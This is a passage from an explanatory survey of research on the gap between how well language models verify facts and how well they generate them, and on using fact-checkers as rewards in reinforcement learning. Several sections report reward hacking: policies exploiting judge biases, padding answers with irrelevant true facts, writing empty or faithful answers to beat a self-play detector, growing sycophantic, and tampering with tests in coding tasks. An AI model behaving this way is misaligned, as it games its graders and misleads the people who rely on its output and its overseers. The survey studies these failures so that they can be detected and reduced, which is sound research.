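Outsiders can't tell how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). One invented fact is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then fine-tuned eight open models on ten differently worded sentences per fact. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

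The training data contained only statements, so the models never practised answering questions about these facts or verifying them. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. They asked each verification question in two forms, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", to offset the models' tendency to agree. Control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, showed that the models had not linked the name to every disease.

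All eight models got better at verifying the invented facts before they got better at stating them. For a while, they could judge the facts well above chance but state almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The gap wasn't visible in the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because a model that has forgotten everything still gets half of the verification questions right by guessing. But verification levelled off higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts, which guessing would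 not explain.

In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models then stated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. The paper calls this a *multi-verse* state. The new training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often have the same defect. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

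These experiments added facts to finished models through short, explicit sentences. Pretraining text is much messier, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that their setup understates the effects.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the flagship models of OpenAI and Google in early 2026. They asked the models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The press covers share prices heavily, basketball somewhat less and old lottery draws hardly at all. They created false answers for the verification questions by changing the closing value by up to 2%, the score by up to ten points, or two of the lottery numbers.

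The results fell into three regimes. A model with very little exposure to a fact can neither state nor verify it. With more exposure, it can verify the fact but not state it, and with enough exposure it can do both. Recent events tended to be in the last regime and older ones in the first two. Share prices reached the last regime earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it in any year.

Basketball games from around 2013 are an example of the middle regime. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of them. When judging scores it was given, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 to judge each claim separately, it will accept only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's about 2% of the time, assuming the two verdicts are independent. Otherwise it will accept both claims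 or neither.

The averages over all three datasets are less impressive. Davidson and colleagues report them as raw gaps, without applying their correction for guessing. The last column below shows how well a model would verify facts if it recognised only those it could state and guessed on the rest.

| Model | States the answer | Verifies correctly | Expected from recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
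| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Every model except Nano scores within about two points of what recall plus guessing predicts, so the averages give no evidence that these models recognise facts they can't state. Averages can hide a gap in the middle regime, and there is one for the 2013 basketball games, where GPT 5.4 scored 84% against a predicted 75%. But Davidson and colleagues also conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, and that conclusion depends on the raw figures. Nano has the widest raw gap, but it declined to state most of the less-covered facts, never declined to verify one, and did worse at verifying them than a coin flip would.

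Another test for the multi-verse state used the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same chart position in the previous or following week than if it was just another song from the top ten.

### Stored facts that a model cannot produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text. Two of the questions ran in reverse, for example asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them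 without reasoning first.

The definitions exaggerate the difference, because a model counted as having stored a fact if it passed one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passed four out of four. The reversed questions are better evidence. Models answered them less accurately than the direct questions, but did equally well on both kinds when they could choose from four options.

Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help models state prices, scores or lottery numbers. The results may differ because Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium reasoning effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Related facts may also make a band's name easier to recall than a closing price.

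*Inside-Out* (2025) tested three models on four kinds of fact and also found answers that a model was unlikely to write but could verify as correct when asked. Probes of the models' internal activity revealed still more knowledge.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found almost no gap between how well models verify facts and how well they state them. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model judge them, discarded the ones it rated poorly and measured how much the share of right answers rose. If 40% of all the answers were right and 55% of the remaining ones were, the gap would be 15 points. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model they tested. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of the questions correctly.

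Davidson and colleagues suggest that these models had already reached the last regime, where the gap has closed. That is hard to reconcile with a model that gets 59% of answers wrong, unless it had barely learned the facts it missed. The type of error may matter more, because Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which are the hardest to detect from its own probabilities, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers.

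### Judging what a model cannot produce

The clearest case of judging without producing comes from a computational task. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on pairs of routes of which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. They then scored new routes by how much the training had changed their probability:

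r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. The true cycle got the higher score in 99.3% of new pairs. When the same model had to write a cycle, it failed every time, even for networks it had trained on.

This can happen because the score depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training triples the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to three in a trillion and leaves incorrect routes unchanged, the scores separate the two perfectly, but the model will still almost never write a correct route. Razin and colleagues prove that even when every correct answer scores at least δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need not have risen by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). These scores are calculated from the model's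 probabilities, not from a verdict the model gave in words, but the result still refutes the idea that a model must learn to produce right answers before anyone can use it to recognise them.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites and needed a way to screen models' answers without an answer key. They tested how reliable this screening was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. From o3-mini to o3, OpenAI's models improved faster at validating answers than at giving them. The o3 model answered 20% of the questions correctly, and 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right.

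In the main comparison of validators, only about 13% of the answers were right, so a baseline that rejected every answer would have scored 87%. The best validator, a multi-stage procedure in which two models had to agree, scored 85.4%. It was still useful as a filter, because 16 of the 40 answers it accepted were right, three times the share among all the answers. However, it also rejected 49 of the 65 right answers.

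Some of o3's improvement over o3-mini came from rejecting more often. With the same simple prompt, o3-mini accepted nearly everything and was 24% accurate, while o3 was 58% accurate. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the same results, rose only from 55% to 67%.

### Models that write better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models learn to generate more readily than they learn to understand. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, asking them either to write a response or to pick the right one from several candidates. On 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at picking. The models also made mistakes about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

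The claim is that models judge less well than people who write equally well, which can be true even of a model that judges better than it writes. The results also depend heavily on what kind of wrong answers the model has to reject. In a news summarisation task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. When writing a summary, a model can choose any good version and leave out whatever is difficult, but when judging, it has to deal with the errors it is given.

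The earlier finding may not hold for newer models. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models can give historically plausible responses, showed models each of their own wrong answers alongside the true answer. All the reasoning models were able to reject their own wrong answers. *Chronologic* notes that this conflicts with the earlier finding, but also that history may be unusually easy to criticise.

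However, choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared models on three versions of the same exam questions. Models scored much higher when choosing from a list than when judging a single answer or writing their own, and their scores on the last two tasks were close. Some of the apparent advantage of verification, including in the multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues, may therefore come from seeing the right answer next to the wrong ones.

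### Leaving valid answers off a list

Many questions have more than one right answer, and a model that judges each answer well may fail to list them all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were asked either to list all the words that fit or to judge them one at a time. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The main error in listing was leaving out words that fit, even though all 15 words were in the prompt.

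The answer format caused part of the difficulty. A form with a box to tick for each word raised the 14-billion-parameter model's listing score from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its judging score of 0.76. When the models were asked to write the rule as a short computer program, the programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so the models had understood the rule and failed only when they had to apply it to the whole list in one pass. Reasoning before answering cut the difference between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1.

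Those remedies need a rule that can be written as code. No such rule generates all the synonyms of a word, and the largest Qwen2.5 model listed only 58% of the synonyms in a standard lexical database. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when models wrote tests for programs. Most models could judge fairly well whether a program was correct, but only 19–42% of correct programs passed the tests written by Qwen2.5 models, mainly because the tests required behaviour that the task did not specify.

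A list of acceptable answers is a simple detector, and developers increasingly have models write such lists to grade other models. If a list is missing a valid answer, the detector marks that answer wrong, and reviewers are unlikely to notice. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer lists and had models look for them. The models flagged lists with a wrong entry 30 percentage points more often than clean lists, but lists with a missing entry only 9 points more often. On the word-rule task, a model trained with reinforcement learning was 1.9 points less accurate when the reward came from model-written lists than when it came from complete lists.

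### What the gap means for training

When a model judges answers better than it writes them, its judgements contain information that its writing doesn't yet use. The simplest way to transfer that information is to sample many answers, keep those the model accepts and fine-tune it on them. The expected improvement is about the size of the gap as Song and colleagues define it, minus whatever the model fails to learn from the fine-tuning. On 4-by-4 Sudokus, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was right 9% of the time, and 26% after filtering by its own verdicts. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, so a given model may be unable to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle.

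When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. A single answer was more likely to be right, but a large batch was less likely to contain at least one right answer, perhaps because the models had rejected right answers that they rarely gave.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, instead train the generator to rank answers as its own judgement does. Raw probabilities are a poor basis for this, because they reflect how common an answer is as well as whether it is right. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked to name one will say "helium" far more often. The method therefore compares an answer's probability with its probability when the prompt asks for a *wrong* answer:

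adjusted score = log p(y | asked for a right answer) − log p(y | asked for a wrong answer)

Suppose a model outputs "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't a noble gas. For the same two prompts, it outputs "oganesson" 0.1% and 0.001% of the time. Both answers are 100 times as likely under the first prompt, so they get the same adjusted score.

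Rodriguez and colleagues tried this method on instruction following, coding and classification, tasks on which the models judged answers better than they generated them. It improved the generator's ranking of right answers above wrong ones by up to 7.3 points of AUROC compared with the best earlier method, without making the model a worse judge. But better ranking does not guarantee better writing, as the Hamiltonian cycle example shows.

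A model's own judgement should help most with facts it can recognise but not yet state. It adds little for facts the model already states reliably. For facts the model has never learned, its approval is only a guess, and training on that guess would make the model more likely to repeat it. After a fact is updated, the model may approve the old answer as well as the new one, so developers need an outside source to remove outdated answers from the training data.

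## Using a detector's score as the reward for a generator

The usual outside source is an automatic fact checker that can search the web. Developers can run one on everything a generator writes during reinforcement learning and use its score as the reward. This can reduce hallucination a lot, but it also teaches the generator other ways to raise the score, such as writing less or changing the subject.

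### From an answer to a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, who built the length-matched preference pairs described earlier, also scored a policy's answers as it wrote them. One step of their training goes like this:

1. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, each with some reasoning first.
2. A language model splits each answer, without the reasoning, into single checkable claims.
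3. A program searches Google for evidence on each claim.
4. A language model reads the search results and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.
5. A formula turns the number of supported claims and the total number of claims into a reward.
6. A variant of GRPO updates the policy, favouring the answers that beat the group's average.

Suppose each of the four answers contains 20 claims, of which 18, 15, 12 and 9 are supported, and the reward is the number of supported claims divided by 21. The rewards are 0.86, 0.71, 0.57 and 0.43, with an average of 0.64. The second answer is above the average, so training makes all of it more likely, including its five unsupported claims.

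Steps 2 to 4 follow VeriScore, an existing fact checker for long answers. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Training on 4,000 prompts produces 16,000 answers, which would take 22 days to check one after another at that speed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in all, by processing sentences, searches and verdicts in parallel on 32 GPUs.

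### Why a detector that works on ordinary text can fail as a reward

Training changes the text that the detector has to judge, and theory predicts the direction of the change. The usual training objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has a known best policy:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training towards this policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, so an answer that the detector wrongly accepts gets the same boost as one it rightly accepts.

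Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right and 80% are wrong. The detector accepts all the right answers and one in 80 of the wrong ones, so it catches 98.75% of wrong answers. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and β is small, nearly all the probability moves to accepted answers, of which 20 in 21 are right. The error rate falls from 80% to about 5%. But the detector catches almost none of the remaining errors, because the 98.75% figure applies to the answers the model gave before training.

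A graded score can produce much worse results. Suppose some flawed style of answer appears once in 10,000 samples but scores 0.1 higher than a right answer. With β = 0.01, the flawed answers gain a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to the right ones and end up outnumbering them 11 to 1. Real training stops well before this limit but moves toward it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, is the classic measurement of this effect. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. Past a certain point, more optimisation lowered the gold model's score, both with reinforcement learning and with sampling many answers and keeping the one the imitation scored highest. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises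 it, the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and then declines.

Ordinary training has no gold score to check the reward against. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by deliberately giving the judge a known flaw. One language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and another added 0.5 whenever it found a particular feature, such as an answer that praised itself. Qwen3-4B was trained on the total. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the flaw, and the total kept rising while the criteria score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained on the criteria score alone and 42.8 for the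 untrained model.

Policies seemed to exploit a flaw in the reward sooner when good answers already had the feature it rewarded. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this early in training with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature among good answers divided by its odds among poor ones. On an instruction-following dataset, certain words that earned a bonus had an odds ratio of 1.09, and the policy was exploiting the bonus by step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and the policy took until step 478 to exploit it. If the pattern holds for factuality, policies should quickly learn to add irrelevant true statements, because good answers tend to contain many true statements.

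The KL penalty slows all this down but isn't a complete defence. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites a result that the penalty fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few texts get enormously inflated scores. The share of supported claims can't exceed 1, so using it as the reward avoids this problem, though it has others.

### Shorter answers and irrelevant facts

Rewarding a generator for the share of its claims that are supported pushes it towards the short, safe answers described earlier. FAITH, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, is an extreme case. Its reward model accepts any answer that appears inside the reference answer, so one word is often enough. After training with FAITH, the model's biographies contained 0.6 claims on average and had the highest precision and the lowest F1@K of any method in the comparison.

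A reward for the number of true claims stops the shortening, but a model could still score well easily by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a milder version of this early in their experiments, when they asked a model about Leon Wildes, the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation. The model called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The fact checker gave this answer a very high score.

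Their reward tries to block both routes:

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·1[preferred to reference]

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The last term adds μ if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model. This comparison is meant to catch answers that ignore the question. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The "+1" prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also affects length. One true claim out of one scores 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91. Adding a claim that has probability q of being true raises the expected value of the first term exactly when q is greater than F/(T + 1), its current value. If an answer has ten claims and all are true, adding an eleventh therefore raises the expected value only if that claim is more than 91% likely to be true.

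The detail term lowers that bar. With λ = 0.1 (and leaving out the relevance term), the same answer gains from an eleventh claim that is only 82% likely to be true. Over a whole answer the effect can be large enough to pay for false claims:

- 10 true claims out of 10 score 0.909 + 0.240 = 1.149.
- 40 true claims out of 50 score 0.784 + 0.371 = 1.156.

The second answer wins with ten false claims in it. With λ = 0.01, the first answer wins easily, by 0.933 to 0.821.

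Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several settings. The results are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
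| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the best precision in the table and far more true claims than the original model, so it would have been chosen on factuality scores alone. But GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The researchers read the answers and found that the policy was adding general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

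The main model is trained for precision and relevance with λ = 0, so the published result doesn't depend on the detail term. Its hallucination rate is 23.1 points lower than the original model's, and it makes 23% more true claims without becoming less helpful. At λ = 0.1, the policy made 88% more true claims than the original model, but it also made six more unsupported claims than the main model, and its win rate again fell below half. Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers here, probably because of the "+1".

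Offline training on preference pairs reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The online reward accounted for relevance and the preference pairs didn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training online rather than offline.

### How far to trust the gains

These experiments used VeriScore for both the training signal and the final measurement. The team ran it with a different language model in each role, which rules out the crudest kind of overfitting, but both versions define a good answer the same way. The team did no human evaluation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

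Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with a tenth of the published number of optimisation steps and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. We can infer little from this about the full training run. Their more useful finding is that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even with the relevance term switched on, because the precision term dominates. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, but the share was similar for every other method that wrote at length, so the short run doesn't show that training caused them.

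They also checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It rejects many true claims because it can't find evidence for them. This makes precision look worse than it is. Using the score as a reward should also push a generator towards well-documented facts and away from obscure ones, even when the generator has the obscure ones right. Nobody seems to have tested that directly.

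### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, which is 1 if a language model judge finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. There were three reasons for this design. First, a graded score can rise slightly when the style changes, and a policy can accumulate many such gains, while a binary score changes only when the verdict does. Second, looking for contradictions avoids penalizing a claim just because the search found nothing about it. Third, the judge reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

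After this training, the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's responses on two sets of long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a policy trained on VeriScore. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the reduction was in wrong claims. On short questions, the model also learned to answer "I don't know", since an abstention doesn't contradict anything.

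The larger difference was in general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. The VeriScore policy wrote vaguer, safer answers. However, this baseline appears to have lacked the relevance term, and the Meta experiments showed that helpfulness falls without it. The comparison therefore supports binary rewards over a precision score alone, but not over the full Meta formula. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training whenever a general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore policy's 23% drop on AlpacaEval suggests that this rule did not prevent large losses in helpfulness.

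Of the rewards tested, only the one that combined a whole-answer judgement with a strict verdict worked. A yes-or-no reward based on VeriScore, with a cut-off at 50%, still made the policy less helpful. When the whole-answer judge gave a rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the judge's bias towards certain styles. A version of VeriScore that counted only contradictions led to less relevant answers.

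Under the strict verdict, adding even a claim that is 98% likely to be true, independently of the rest, lowers the expected reward by 2%, so the reward itself never favours detail. Detail therefore depends on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a model that already writes detailed answers. In the experiments, one policy trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 stopped this.

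Long answers also produce little training signal. If an answer makes 30 claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, it passes only 4% of the time. In a group of eight such answers, all eight fail 71% of the time, and the prompt then gives GRPO no training signal.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, got a less favorable result with a similar reward, which was 1 only if no sentence was unsupported or contradicted. On Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without such a sentence rose from 21% to 41%. But the answers covered less of what the question called for (the coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33), and the number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the number of factual sentences fell by more than half, and answers became much shorter within a few training steps. These results may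 differ from those of Chen, Asai and colleagues partly because the two studies defined errors differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues failed an answer if any sentence merely lacked support, which makes every extra sentence riskier.

### Rewarding the facts a question calls for

Counting true claims rewards detail of any kind. An alternative is to list in advance the facts a good answer should include. For each question, Wang, Yang and colleagues had two language models draft lists of required and optional points, and a third merge them. Optional points counted only if an answer covered all the required ones.

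Training Qwen3-4B with a reward for coverage alone raised its coverage score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, and the share of answers with no unsupported sentence fell from 21% to 10%. A compromise reward put a weight of 0.5 on having no unsupported sentences, 0.4 on coverage and 0.1 on whether a judge preferred the answer. Coverage rose to 0.50 and the share of fully supported answers to 27%. The strict reward achieved 41% fully supported answers but reduced their content, while the compromise increased it. The compromise also improved creative writing, which the strict reward had damaged.

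These lists can include points the generator has never learned, and rewarding it for covering them encourages guessing. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their lists from the generator's own answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The important claims that passed became the checklist for that question. They also trained a small detector on the passed and failed claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

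The training reward combines three main scores: the share of all checklist items that the answer states correctly, the share of attempted items that it gets right, and the small detector's average score over all claims. Minor terms cover general quality, length and format. An irrelevant fact does not raise either checklist score, but it can still raise the detector's average.

On a benchmark of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the base model, Qwen2.5-14B, had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.66. Using the detector as the only factual reward raised precision to 0.72 but lowered recall to 0.37. Using only the checklist raised recall slightly, to 0.68, and lowered precision to 0.42. The best mixture of the two gave the detector half the weight and improved on the base model in both measures, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68.

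This approach is also fast, because training needs no searches. After a one-off preparation of about 20 hours, scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore on the same parallel set-up. However, a small frozen detector that judges truth from memory is the kind of learned reward that Gao and colleagues found a policy can over-optimise. The checklist can also encourage only facts that the base model already produced in at least one of eight attempts.

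*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages padding more simply, by subtracting a fixed penalty ε for every claim. A true claim receives 1 − ε and a false one −ε, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only when its probability of being true is greater than ε. Under the Meta formula, that threshold depends on how good the rest of the answer is, whereas a fixed penalty lets the developer set one threshold for all claims. The method also applies the reward only to the words of the claims, so that it doesn't disturb the confidence estimates the model gives alongside them. It does not by itself discourage claims that are true but irrelevant, which still receive 1 − ε.

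### Labelling the reasoning instead of rewarding the answer

Another option is to use the detector only to prepare training examples, and not in reinforcement learning. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) take this approach, *calibration-aware generation*, in *Only Say What You Know*. A reasoning model often considers several possibilities before it answers, and a mistaken idea in its reasoning can normally pass into the answer. The researchers scored each step of the reasoning with VeriScore and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revised the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. They fine-tuned the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

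The revision alone raised the average factuality score of the training answers from 68% to 80%. After fine-tuning, F1 on five benchmarks of long answers rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. In a separate test, relabeling some unreliable reasoning steps as reliable made the answers longer, and relabeling some reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter, so the model was using its labels.

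Because the detector labels a fixed set of texts once, the policy cannot search for the detector's mistakes during training, but it still learns any that are in the labels. Answers from the Qwen models still became 56–63% shorter with this method, though their F1 scores rose.

Luo and colleagues ran the two reward-based methods for comparison. Neither the VeriScore reward nor the binary reward changed F1 by as much as one point on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the same models on which Chen, Asai and colleagues reported large reductions in hallucination. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised F1 from 61.5 to about 68. F1 also counts how much an answer covers, which explains part of the difference between the two sets of Qwen results, but a policy that kept its correct claims and dropped most of its wrong ones should have gained on F1 too. Results with these rewards evidently depend heavily on the model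 and the training details.

### Updating a detector as the generator changes

If a generator stops making the errors that a fixed detector was trained on, the obvious response is to keep training the detector. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of one model. The generator reads a document and writes an answer that the document does not support. The detector tries ten times to catch the error, and the generator's reward is the share of attempts that fail. If all ten fail, the reward is zero, so this rewards errors that are hard but not impossible to detect. The researchers then train the detector on the new errors, mixed with faithful answers, and start another round.

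They tested Qwen3-4B on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, scored here by macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. The detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the generator stayed fixed and the detector got the same amount of training, the score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. Training on the unchanged generator's errors helped in the first round but hurt in the second, perhaps because the detector had begun to learn quirks of a dataset that was now too easy.

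The generator also hacked its reward. It was supposed to write hallucinations that the detector would miss, but it wrote faithful answers, the simplest way to get past the detector. It received the maximum reward of 1.0, although none of the ten answers that Yang, Liang and colleagues read by hand was a hallucination. They added a check that the answer really conflicted with the document or went beyond it. The generator then switched to empty answers and refusals, and they had to penalise those too.

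This is good evidence that detectors need fresh errors. It is weaker evidence about training useful generators, because this generator was trained to write falsehoods, so nobody would deploy it. *RLAC* (2025) is more relevant to useful generators. It trains a generator to write accurate answers, together with a *critic*, a detector that reads each answer and picks the claim it rates most likely to be wrong. An external checker then looks up that claim in Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets the reward, and otherwise the generator does. A perfect critic would always pick a false claim if the answer contained one, so checking that single claim would show whether the whole answer was free of errors.

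On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. Training on checks of every fact gave 87% but took 5.7 times as many checks. The number of correct facts per biography rose from 22.5 to 24.3, so the policy did not improve simply by saying less, though the fixed length would have made that difficult anyway. The experiment was small, with biographies of 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The external checker also stayed the same throughout, so although the critic can adapt to the generator's changing mistakes, neither model gets a signal about mistakes the checker can't recognise.

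The last approach keeps the reward model unchanged and trains a second model to detect when a policy is exploiting it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train a "hacker" to get high scores from a frozen reward model by any means. An "auditor" learns to tell the hacker's answers from good ones, using the reward model's internal activity. When they train the real policy, they multiply each reward by the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a chosen power, so an answer that is almost certainly an exploit by the auditor's estimate earns almost nothing.

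They tested this on sycophancy, where a model abandons a right answer because the user disagrees. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the sycophancy rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 34% to 68%. With the auditor, the rate was 36%, and the model was almost as helpful as before (78.6 against 79.2). Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers, which is the more obvious use of the same data, gave a rate of 43% and cut helpfulness to 70.4. In programming tasks, where a policy can cheat by tampering with the tests, the cheating rate was 57% with ordinary training, 32% after retraining the reward model and 18% with the auditor.

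None of these tests involved a factuality detector. An auditor might well learn to recognise padding with irrelevant facts, which looks different from a normal answer, but it has less to detect in a confident false date, which looks much like a confident true one. The auditor also stays frozen while the real policy trains. Beigi, Jin and colleagues argue that an auditor trained against a deliberate hacker can handle the milder pressure of ordinary training, but a long enough run could lead the policy to exploits the hacker never tried.

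## When the people or models judging the output cannot check it

The fact checkers described so far checked text against sources such as web pages or Wikipedia. There is no answer key for a summary of a 300-page report or for a new scientific argument, so a person or another model has to judge it, and either can be wrong. An error the judge misses affects only that text if the judge is just labeling finished text, but using the judge's approval as the reward in training makes missed errors more common, as happens with a flawed fact checker.

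### Is judging work easier than producing it?

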